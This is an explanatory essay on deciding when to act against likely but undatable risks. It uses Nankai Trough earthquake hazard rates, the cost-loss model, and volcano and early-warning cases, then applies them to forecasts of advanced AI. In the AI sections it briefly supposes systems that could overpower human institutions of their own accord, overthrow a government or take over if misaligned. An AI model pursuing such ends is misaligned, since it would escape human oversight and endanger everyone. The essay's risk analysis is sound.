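# Acting on risks that are likely to occur but cannot be dated

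## What it means for an event to be likely but undatable

Some dangers will probably arrive within a few decades, but nobody can say in which year. Banking crises and great earthquakes on known faults are examples, and many researchers would add artificial intelligence powerful enough to do catastrophic harm. Anyone preparing for such an event has to decide when to spend money, when to warn the public and how long to keep precautions up without knowing when it will happen.

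There are unusually good estimates of the earthquake risk at the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench about 800 kilometres long off Japan's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The plates stick, strain builds up, and every century or so they break free in an earthquake of magnitude 8 or 9. The last one, in 1946, killed more than 1,300 people. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), from Japan's science and technology agency, JST, gives the government's worst case for the next one as 298,000 dead. From 2018 until January 2025, the official chance of such an earthquake within 30 years was 70 to 80 percent. The leaflet *南海トラフ地震臨時情報とは*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts the chance in any ordinary week at about 0.1 percent.

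Those two figures describe the same danger, and the hazard rate connects them. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* is constant, the chance of getting through *t* years without the event is e^(−*ht*). If the chance of an earthquake within thirty years is 75 percent, the middle of the old official range, the chance of thirty quiet years is 25 percent. Then e^(−30*h*) = 1/4, and *h* = ln 4 / 30, which is about 4.6 percent a year, or 0.09 percent a week. Dividing 75 by 30 gives only 2.5 percent a year, which is too low because each year's hazard rate applies only if all the earlier years were quiet. A family can reasonably ignore the earthquake when planning a weekend at the beach, but a city has to consider it when building a hospital behind the same beach.

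The long-run figure is less certain than it looks. In September 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee replaced its single estimate, by then "about 80 percent", with two ranges, 60 to 90 percent or more and 20 to 50 percent. The revision came from a review of the committee's method, not from any change under the sea floor, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025). The old estimate relied on a model in which a bigger slip in one earthquake means a longer wait for the next. Historical records from the port of Murotsu show that the ground rose about 1.8 metres in 1707, 1.1 metres in 1854 and 1.0 metre in 1946. The waits after the first two earthquakes were 147 and 91 years. That fits the model, but it is only two data points, and the committee now attaches an error of about half a metre to each of the two older measurements.

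The higher range comes from a model that uses the uplift records and allows for their errors. The lower range comes from the method the committee uses for other offshore faults, which considers only the dates of past earthquakes, on average about 117 years apart. The committee could find no scientific ground for ranking one model above the other. It advised officials who have to quote a number to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt, and JST warns readers against merging the two into a single range of 20 to 90 percent. Converted into constant hazard rates, the lower range is 0.7 to 2.3 percent a year and the higher range is 3.1 to 7.7 percent a year. The estimates for this one fault therefore span a tenfold difference, even though the country's records of great earthquakes go back to 684. Both ranges remained in place after the committee's January 2026 update.

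*Rethinking the Nankai Trough Threat* (2025) discusses a book by the geophysicist Katsutada Kaminuma, who expects the next great earthquake between 2045 and 2095. This is roughly 1946, the year of the last one, plus the usual interval of 100 to 150 years. After the 1854 earthquake, the same rule would have predicted the next one no earlier than 1954, but it came in 1946. Naoshi Hirata, who heads the government's committee, said only that the next earthquake may be more than thirty years away or may come within a year, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025).

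Another rupture of the Nankai Trough is likely but undatable, since nobody seriously doubts that it will happen but nobody can say when. This is a narrower condition than being uncertain. An eclipse or the expiry of a treaty has a known date, and planners can count backwards from it. A repeat of the magnitude-9 earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan in 2011 is unlikely. The committee puts its chance over the next hundred years at almost zero, because only a few percent of the usual interval between such earthquakes has passed. Other events may not be possible at all, and people have to argue about how they could happen before a hazard rate means much. AI is harder to place, because some of what people fear from it is likely but undatable and some is of this disputed kind.

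### Learning from quiet years

Japan has now gone eighty years without a great Nankai earthquake. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on how the hazard behaves over time.

If the rate is constant and known, quiet years carry no information about when the next event will come. A die that has gone twenty throws without a six is as likely to show one on the next throw as it was on the first. The committee uses such a model for faults whose last rupture it cannot date, and it leaves those probabilities unchanged when it recalculates the others each January (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について*, 2026).

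For Nankai, the committee uses models in which the earthquake rate rises as strain accumulates. Each year without a Nankai earthquake adds about a percentage point to the thirty-year probability, an official told AFP (Fortune, 2025). In January 2025 the official figure changed from "70 to 80 percent" to "about 80 percent", but most of the apparent increase was rounding, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency in *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025).

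The weekly figure of 0.1 percent is also less reliable if the rate is rising. In the January 2026 update, the dates-only model gave a probability of 20 to 50 percent for the next thirty years but only 0.2 to 10 percent for the next ten. A constant rate that produced 50 percent in thirty years would produce 21 percent in ten. Under the dates-only model, then, most of the risk falls in the later decades, and 0.1 percent overstates the risk for next week by a factor of five or more. Under the model that includes the uplift records, the ten-year range reaches 40 percent, and 0.1 percent is about right for the top of that range.

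The case that matters most for new dangers is a constant rate that nobody knows. Suppose an event has either a 10 percent chance each year or a 1 percent chance each year, and at the outset the two seem equally plausible. Ten quiet years follow. Under the higher rate, the probability of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. Under the lower rate it is about 0.90. Bayes' rule then gives the higher rate a probability of

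0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90) ≈ 0.28.

After a quiet decade, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to about 28, and the estimated chance of the event in the coming year falls from 5.5 percent to 3.5. It is reasonable to relax a little, but only a little, because the chance of the event within the following thirty years is still 45 percent, down from 61 at the start. A single quiet year lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 percent to 47.6.

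The same calculation is less suited to AI, because it assumes the odds stay the same every year, and the AI systems of 2026 are not those of 2020. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale people warn about, but another year without one need not lower the estimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI on software tasks, provides one measure of how much the systems have changed. It records how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. The best result was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

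Suppose that only systems above some level of capability could cause a catastrophe, and that no system has yet reached it. Then every year so far was certain to be quiet, whether the danger beyond that level is 10 percent a year or 1 percent. Quiet years therefore don't favor either rate, and odds that started at fifty-fifty stay there. Meanwhile, growing capability is evidence that systems are getting closer to that level. Forecasters on the website Metaculus behaved accordingly. Over two uneventful years, they moved their expected date for the first general AI sixteen years closer, from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

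Years without a disaster are still some evidence. Each new generation of AI that people use widely without disaster rules out the idea that its level of capability was enough to cause one. A sceptic can fairly cite this, but cannot extend it to systems that do not exist yet.

### Arrival and catastrophe

Forecasts about AI conflate two events, the arrival of AI with dangerous capability and a catastrophe that such AI causes. Dangerous capability means roughly that the AI could overpower human institutions if someone directed it to or it pursued that end itself. The probability of such a catastrophe is the probability of arrival multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given arrival, and most of the disagreement is about the latter. Two people may agree on an 80 percent chance of arrival this century. If one thinks catastrophe would follow half the time and the other thinks 1 percent of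 the time, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 40 percent and 0.8 percent.

The arrival of advanced AI looks fairly similar to the Nankai earthquake, in that it seems likely but cannot be dated. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to Leo Szilard's warning to the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could see that such weapons were possible but could not have said that the first test was six years away. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since we know that nuclear weapons were built. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a demanding definition, will exist before 2100.

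People who doubt that strong AGI will arrive mostly doubt that it will arrive soon. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk published by AI as Normal Technology, treats AI as an ordinary technology in its effects. It holds that this view is right unless and until some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, adherents of this view and the *AI 2027* team, who wrote a well-known scenario of very fast progress, both accept that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. Both also see a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but they differ on how big it is. The normal-technology side expects people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

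Researchers who build these systems also give reasons for delay. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reported a 2026 conversation in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three of them why an intelligence explosion might not have happened by 2036. Beren Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every test and still fail to cope with the messy physical and commercial world. Charlie O'Neill thought that further progress might need a new kind of architecture that current systems can't invent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, cited models' poor research judgement, but still guessed that AI would surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three or four years.

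The exception in the normal-technology argument is now the centre of the debate. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster describes moving within a few months from "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main evidence is that AI already speeds up AI research at the leading companies. Patel has long held, and repeats in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. That limitation would matter less if AI research turned out not to require learning on the job.

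The likelihood of catastrophe is much more contested. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as settled that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Yet 57.5 percent of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and 69.8 percent of its superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), expect AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be somewhat or very positive. These views do not quite contradict Hubinger's, because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 10 percent chance of a terrible one.

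In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball reports the estimates by Hubinger and Hinton but rejects the whole exercise, objecting more to the framing than to the numbers. He argues that the AI industry has cultivated a myth of its own genius, and that journalists repeat its employees' probabilities without asking where they come from. He is right on the second point. Seismologists can show which earthquakes and which model produced "20 to 50 percent", and no comparable record supports "greater than 10". But even if the industry did impose the story, as Ball charges, people with an interest in a claim may still be correct. The charge also fits poorly with his own history of the story, which includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

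A decade without catastrophe would not show whether Hubinger's view is right either. The lower bound of that view is a 10 percent chance over ten years, a hazard rate of about 1 percent a year, which leaves a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe occurs in the decade.

### How wide the forecasts are

Most published forecasts of arrival are distributions, though newspapers tend to reduce them to a single year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord collected several and added his own, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval running from three years to a hundred. Two later figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026) between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI. Another comes from *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026) in which Christiano,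 who heads the Alignment Research Center, spoke as a private citizen.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, absent any slowing down | Patel |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80 percent interval from 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
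| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 | Patel |
| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion; separately, full automation | About 20 percent before 2029; median 2040 for full automation | Patel |
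| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80 percent before 2100; if so, median 2050, with the middle half from 2039 to 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Some of the apparent disagreement between the rows comes from their forecasting different things. An AI might match top experts at AI research years before it is cheap enough, and good enough at everything else, to meet the panel's definition. The panel's well-known median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel's forecast leaves a 20 percent chance that it won't, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent and the overall median is somewhere in the later 2050s. Superforecasters on the panel gave 2047 on the same assumption.

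Individual forecasters also change their estimates. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do almost all remote jobs was 2027. It later moved to 2030 for the tougher milestone in the table, in an early-2026 distribution that put 28 percent on arrival by January 2029. By November, Kokotajlo put more than 50 percent on a similar milestone by about the same date. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil gave the difficulty of agency and common sense for AI among the reasons for expecting a longer wait. Erdil's median was once 2045 for automating remote work and is now 2040 for full automation.

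Kokotajlo's earlier distribution shows how quiet years would change a forecast of this shape. Ord divides it by American presidential terms: 28 percent in the current one, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. If nothing has arrived by January 2029, the chance for the following four years is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49 percent. If nothing has arrived by January 2033, it is 13 out of 37, or 35 percent. The hazard first rises, as it does on a loaded fault, because capability is growing, then falls because a long enough delay would suggest an obstacle. Neither the seismologist's rising rate nor the unknown constant rate describes AI on its own, so the interpretation of a quiet year depends on which effect is assumed to dominate by then.

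Ord's own distribution includes about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. That is 4.5 percent a year, nearly the same rate as the old official figure for Nankai.

### Where the earthquake comparison fails

People can hasten or delay AI, but they can't change how fast the Philippine Sea plate moves, and forecasting its next rupture has no effect on it. Christiano's 1 in 3 holds only if AI development does not slow down, and he wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's chance of a disastrous outcome as 50 percent if developers press ahead as fast as they can. A forecast of AI's arrival is therefore partly a forecast of policy. If governments took an alarming forecast seriously and slowed development,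 the predicted date would pass without AI's arrival, and an observer would have trouble telling whether the forecast had been wrong from the start.

An AI catastrophe may also leave no second chance, in which case the first protections would have to work. The Nankai Trough has ruptured at least nine times since 684, and each time the survivors could rebuild with some knowledge of what had failed. Christiano says of AI able to overthrow a government that "it would be hard for humanity to recover". Yudkowsky and Soares see a strong chance that nobody will know how near smarter-than-human AI is until it is too late for countries to act. Seismologists estimate hazard rates from past ruptures, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count.

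## The cost of acting too early and the cost of acting too late

A council that grits its roads on a night that turns out mild has wasted the salt. If it leaves them untreated on an icy night, it pays for the crashes. Meteorologists weigh these two mistakes with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Protecting costs an amount *C* whether or not the event happens. Going unprotected costs *L* if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, going unprotected costs *pL* on average, so protecting is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, or

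*p* > *C*/*L*.

The cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. It tends to be low in practice. Richardson gives 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

With a ratio of 0.125, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. On nights when the chance is barely above that, almost seven gritted nights in eight will be free of ice. Each of those is a false alarm, meaning a warning or protective action after which the event does not occur within the period in question. A council that avoided all false alarms would be gritting too seldom. The opposite error is a miss, an event that occurs with no warning given or no protection in place.

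Protection rarely prevents the whole loss. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* therefore assumes that users who act in time still suffer a reduced loss. If protection prevents a share *e* of the loss, the threshold probability for acting becomes *C*/(*eL*). If gritting prevented only half the cost of the crashes, the council should grit only when the chance of ice reached one in four.

### Adding a hazard rate

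The gritting decision concerns a single night. For an event with no date, the yearly hazard rate, λ, replaces the probability *p*. Suppose for now that λ is constant, that the event happens only once, and that costs and benefits count for less the further off they are, at a discount rate *r*.

A standing measure is a protection kept in force all the time, such as a programme of inspections. If it costs *c* a year, it pays when

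λ*eL* > *c*,

because λ*eL* is the loss it prevents in an average year. The event's date does not appear in this condition, and neither does the discount rate, since each year's cost and each year's protection arrive together. For a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, a loss of 1,000 and a measure that prevents 40 percent of it, the most worth paying is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 a year.

A sea wall is different, because the builder pays once, at the start, and the benefit comes whenever the event does. A benefit of *eL* arriving after *t* years is worth *eL* exp(−*rt*) today. The event arrives around year *t* with probability density λ exp(−λ*t*). Averaging over all possible dates gives

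*eL* ∫₀^∞ λ exp(−λ*t*) exp(−*rt*) d*t* = *eL*λ/(λ + *r*).

A one-time investment *K* is worthwhile if it is below this amount. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3 percent, the amount is 400 × 0.05/0.08 = 250. Without discounting, it would be 400, because an event with a constant hazard rate is certain to happen eventually.

A wall also has a lead time, which is how long a protective measure takes to become effective once work on it begins. If the lead time is *m* years, the measure helps only if the event happens after that, so the integral starts at *m* instead of zero. This multiplies the benefit by exp(−(λ + *r*)*m*). A lead time of five years reduces the value of 250 to about 168, mostly because there is a 22 percent chance that the event happens before the work is finished. Discounting accounts for the rest of the reduction.

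The table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Hazard rate per year | Most worth paying each year for a standing measure | Most worth paying once, effective immediately | Most worth paying once, effective after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 100 | 82 |
| 2.5% | 10 | 182 | 138 |
| 5% | 20 | 250 | 168 |
| 10% | 40 | 308 | 161 |
| 20% | 80 | 348 | 110 |

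A higher hazard rate always makes an immediate measure more valuable, but a slow one loses value once the hazard is high enough, because the event is likely to come first. At 20 percent a year, the event has a 63 percent chance of coming within the five years. Two people who put the hazard rate at 2.5 and 10 percent differ fourfold on the value of a standing measure, but they almost agree on the value of the slow investment (138 and 161 in the last column).

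These values count only the first event. A wall that survived one Nankai earthquake and protected against the next would be worth more. If the wall lasted forever, it would be worth paying at most *eL*λ/*r* for immediate protection, or about 667 with *r* at 5 percent. The lower, first-event figure is the right one for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Whether to start now

Suppose a measure costs 200, works at once and is worth 250, for a net gain of 50. If it is postponed for five years and the event has not happened by then, the hazard rate and the net gain will be the same as they are today. But the gain has to be discounted for the five-year delay, and there is a 22 percent chance that the event happens first and the gain is lost. Together these multiply the gain by exp(−0.4), so waiting is worth about 34. If the hazard rate is constant and there is nothing to learn by waiting,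 it is better to take a worthwhile measure now than after a delay of any length.

Waiting a year saves about 6 in interest on the 200, plus an expected 10 from the 5 percent chance that the event comes first and the money is never needed. But it gives up 20 in expected protection, for a net loss of about 4.

If the hazard is rising, waiting can be the better choice. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent now and rises by half a percentage point each year. Waiting through the first year gives up 4 in expected protection and saves 8. The loss and the saving become equal when λ reaches *rK*/(*eL* − *K*), which is 3 percent in this example, so the best time to act is four years from now. A city that believes the dates-only model of the Nankai Trough is in this situation, because that model puts most of the risk in later decades.

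A lead time can remove that reason to wait. If the same measure takes five years to become effective, it is best to start immediately, even though the hazard rate is still only 1 percent. The measure is then worth about 218 against its cost of 200, and every year of delay reduces the gain. AI capability is growing and the hazard is probably rising with it, so the case for starting later is better for precautions that people can put in place quickly than for slow ones. The calculation assumes that nobody learns anything in the meantime, but the prospect of better information can also be a reason to wait.

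### Testing the threshold on volcanoes

Eruptions are rare at any one volcano, but closing a summit does little harm compared with hikers being killed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for eruption warnings. The researchers ran a machine-learning model, trained on seismic records from 24 volcanoes, on past data from five others. Every ten minutes, the model turned the previous 96 hours of shaking into a score for an eruption in the next 48 hours, and an alarm started when the score passed a threshold. The researchers then compared the cost of false alarms and missed eruptions with the cost of never acting.

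| Volcano | False alarm, million US dollars a day | Missed eruption, million US dollars | Cost-loss ratio | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5% | 36% |
| Ontake, Japan | 1 | 400 | 0.25% | 90% |
| Ruapehu, New Zealand | 0.5 | 75 | 0.7% | 46% |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.5 | 30 | 1.7% | 40% |
| Bezymianny, Russia | 1 | 250 | 0.4% | 38% |

Ontake killed 63 people in 2014, and Whakaari killed 22 in 2019. For the other three volcanoes, the losses are hypothetical. Bezymianny is remote, so losses there would come mainly from aircraft flying into ash.

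The result at Ontake is the most striking. Over 2013 and 2014, the model would have raised 40 false alarms and caught the one eruption. Forty closures at $1 million each cost $40 million, which is 90 percent less than the $400 million that Ardid and colleagues assign to a missed eruption. It would have taken 400 false alarms for the closures to cost as much as a missed eruption. Hikers might well have stopped taking the closures seriously long before that, and the cost figures leave out this loss of trust.

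A quiet spell makes the same policy look wasteful. Ruapehu had two minor eruptions and no deaths in the period, and by the end of it, acting on the forecasts had cost more in total than doing nothing. The 46 percent saving depends on scenarios in which an eruption catches people on the ski fields.

Ardid and colleagues ran their test in hindsight, so they could see which threshold would have worked best, whereas an agency has to choose one in advance. For Whakaari they used a more cautious threshold than the best one, which makes that result less favorable than it could have been. They also assume that officials always act on an alarm and that evacuation removes every person from danger. The forecasts were judged on only six eruptions, one at Ontake and five at Whakaari. The dollar totals are also hard to follow, because the reported saving of up to $220 million at Whakaari is more than twice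 the cost of five missed eruptions at $20 million each.

The best threshold at Whakaari in hindsight, a score of about 0.89, also appears to conflict with the cost-loss rule, because a cost-loss ratio of 2.5 percent suggests acting at a far lower probability. The most likely explanation is that the score is not a calibrated probability, so 0.89 does not mean an 89 percent chance of eruption. Richardson's rule holds only for forecasts whose stated probabilities match how often the event happens. The same caution applies to comparing a published "probability of doom" with a cost-loss ratio.

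The people who pay for false alarms are often different from the people a correct alarm would save. When Whakaari is closed, tour operators lose income, but most of the people an eruption would kill are visitors. An owner who bears the whole cost of a closure and little of the loss from an eruption has a much higher cost-loss ratio than the country does.

### Why earthquake alerts should go out early

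Earthquake early warning gives people a few seconds' notice. Sensors detect a rupture, software estimates how strongly the ground will shake at each place, and an alert goes out before the damaging waves arrive. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that alerting people only when the expected shaking is strong enough to cause damage would miss most of the damage.

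One study ran an imaginary earthquake warning system on ten million simulated earthquakes, giving it the exact size and position of each one instantly. Even so, the shaking at a given spot commonly differs from the best estimate by a factor of two. For a user who suffers damage above 20 percent of the acceleration of gravity, alerts sent only when the predicted shaking reached that level missed 72 percent of damaging earthquakes. Few small earthquakes shake a place much harder than expected, but small earthquakes so outnumber large ones that those few make up most of the damaging cases.

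Users of an earthquake warning system can choose how likely damage must be before they act. If they act only when damage is at least 90 percent likely, 6 percent of alerts are false, but the system misses 98 percent of damaging earthquakes. If they act at a 10 percent chance, the system catches 73 percent of damaging earthquakes, but 70 percent of alerts are false.

When damage would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, as with ducking under a desk for a few seconds, the obvious policy saves 28 percent of the preventable cost. Acting at a 5 percent chance saves 80 percent, although 79 percent of the alerts are then false.

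The advantage disappears when the precaution is expensive. Minson and colleagues imagine a printer who loses $1,000 when strong shaking jams the presses, and who can prevent this by stopping them, which costs $200. Even perfect alerts would save the printer at most 80 percent of the loss, because each correct alert still costs $200. If the presses jam at the same level of shaking as in the example above, the study's formula gives a saving of about 4 percent for acting at a 5 percent chance, compared with 24 percent for acting at a 10 percent chance. Nuclear power stations are an extreme case, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits them.

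### Guadeloupe in 1976 and Armero in 1985

Two volcanic crises illustrate the mistakes of evacuating too early and too late. Ardid and colleagues cite both, but they place the first on Saint Vincent and date the second to 1975.

La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, became restless in July 1975. When it exploded on 8 July 1976, 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Scientists then reported fresh glass in an ash sample, which would have meant new magma was near the surface. The report later proved wrong. On 15 August the authorities evacuated about 70,000 people, who stayed away for four to six months. The volcano threw out old rock and ash in 26 explosions, but the devastating eruption that people feared never came, and nobody died.

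Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, report that the evacuation cost an estimated 60 percent or so of the island's annual GDP. It also reinforced an existing policy of moving the banana port away from the capital, Basse-Terre, which did serious long-term damage to the town's economy. Many islanders still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and the episode left a lasting distrust of scientists.

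Whether the evacuation was a mistake depends on what people could have known at the time. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) applies a network of probabilities drawn from expert judgement to the observations available in 1976. For 31 August, it gives a probability of about 0.4 to a magmatic eruption and 0.5 to no eruption. If evacuating costs 0.6 years of the island's GDP and the probability of a magmatic eruption is 0.4, evacuation is worthwhile when it would prevent a loss of more than 1.5 years of GDP. An eruption that killed a large part of 70,000 people would surely have exceeded that. The decision was therefore defensible even though no magmatic eruption followed. However, the experts who supplied the probabilities in 2014 already knew how the crisis had ended.

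Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, had its last major eruption in 1595. The National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* gives an average interval of 160 to 400 years between major eruptions, equivalent to a constant hazard rate of 0.25 to 0.6 percent a year. Volcanic unrest began in late 1984, and scientists recognised that several towns lay in the path of possible mudflows. The government was unwilling to accept the economic and political harm of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

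Ash began to fall on the town of Armero on the afternoon of 13 November 1985. That evening, members of the regional emergency committee asked for the town to be prepared for evacuation, and the regional Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation by radio at about half past seven. The main eruption began just after nine and melted ice around the crater. The mudflow reached Armero sometime after eleven, and about 22,000 people died there. According to the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), local officials may have had as much as an hour and three quarters to sound a general alert, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* reports that the disaster affected more than 200,000 people across the region and caused $218 million in damage.

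Misses are worse than false alarms, but the two precautions also differed greatly in how much they would disrupt people's lives. Emptying a town for months is ruinous, as it was in Guadeloupe. Sending the people of Armero uphill for one night would have meant some hours in the rain, so it would have been worth doing even if the probability of disaster was tiny. A government that treats evacuation as a single, drastic measure can overlook the option of a brief one.

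Evacuating Armero on short notice depended on preparations that take much longer than half an hour. The National Research Council doubted that a vague call to leave in darkness and rain, issued before anyone had seen the mudflows, would have worked. Few residents had clear instructions about mudflows, and the mayor reportedly expected any mud to move slowly. A meeting to settle how officials would pass a warning on to the town was due on 15 November, two days after the disaster. In the model's terms, an alarm at Armero would have prevented only a modest share of the loss until these preparations were complete.

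### What early and late action cost in AI

Requiring an AI company to report its safety tests costs little, while halting development of the most capable systems could cost a great deal. The cost-loss rule therefore sets a separate threshold for each precaution, and a government can reasonably require reporting at a probability of harm that would not justify a halt.

The biggest drawback of acting early may be that it delays benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing and disease, which advanced AI might cure. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, if success raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, a risk of up to 97 percent would be acceptable,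 because a person with 40 years left would live longer on average by taking any gamble with more than a 40 in 1,400 chance of survival.

The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject. In the online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems and that people would nevertheless quote it in favour of speed. Bostrom replied that it covers one component of a fuller view and that he would not endorse it all things considered. The paper often favours moving quickly to the threshold of general AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Even allowing for the criticism, lives are lost through delay, and anyone proposing a long delay should count them.

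Early rules may also be aimed at the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A rule based on what systems can't yet do may be obsolete before it takes effect, and forecasts of particular abilities have been poor enough to make this a real worry. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in one test, FrontierMath, to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than 25 percent of them, whereas earlier models had solved 2 percent.

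A company or country that slows down alone can also lose ground to its rivals, and if those rivals are less careful, slowing down prevents less of the harm. An agreement binding all the leading developers would avoid much of this problem, but it would take longer to negotiate.

Acting late can allow the harm to occur and rule out measures that would have worked earlier. Kolt and colleagues compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which is far more effective before the disease has spread than afterwards, when officials know much more about it. They suggest that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time even as the evidence improves. For example, once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. A rule requiring tests before publication can prevent the release of a dangerous model only if it takes effect before the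 model is published.

### When the loss has no limit

Some would call the loss from an AI catastrophe infinite if it could kill everyone. Then λ*eL* exceeds any cost, however small the hazard rate and however weak the measure, and the formula would justify every proposed precaution. Critics of AI regulation can fairly object that an argument that could justify anything doesn't help us decide what to do.

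Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. Notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* caution that a catastrophe can ruin a client even if its probability is below the client's cost-loss ratio. Minimising average expense makes sense for a council that grits roads every winter, because its good and bad nights even out, but someone whom a single loss would ruin has reason to protect at a lower probability. Extinction is an extreme case, so it deserves more weight than minimising average expense gives it, though the loss is not infinite.

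*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) defends early regulation without relying on an exact probability. It responds to an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, now AI as Normal Technology, that estimates of extinction risk are too speculative to guide policy. Tokson recommends the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He is right that governments often regulate risks they can't quantify. But if extinction remains possible with or without regulation, the two policies have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Tokson also limits the rule to risks that are more than trivial, and deciding which ones qualify requires at least a rough probability.

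Another reply is to put a finite value on the loss. Ardid and colleagues cite official values for preventing one death of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. At the American figure, eight billion lives are worth $100 quadrillion. If the hazard rate were 0.1 percent a year, a measure that prevented 1 percent of that loss would be worth $1 trillion a year, or about $200 billion at the New Zealand figure. If the hazard rate were 1 percent a year and the measure prevented 10 percent of the loss, it would be worth $100 trillion a year at the American figure, which is roughly the output of the whole world and more than anybody could pay. Officials derive these values from what people will give up to avoid small risks, and the values stop making sense when the bill exceeds everyone's income. A finite value therefore removes the infinity, but a large enough estimate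 of the risk can still justify almost any expense.

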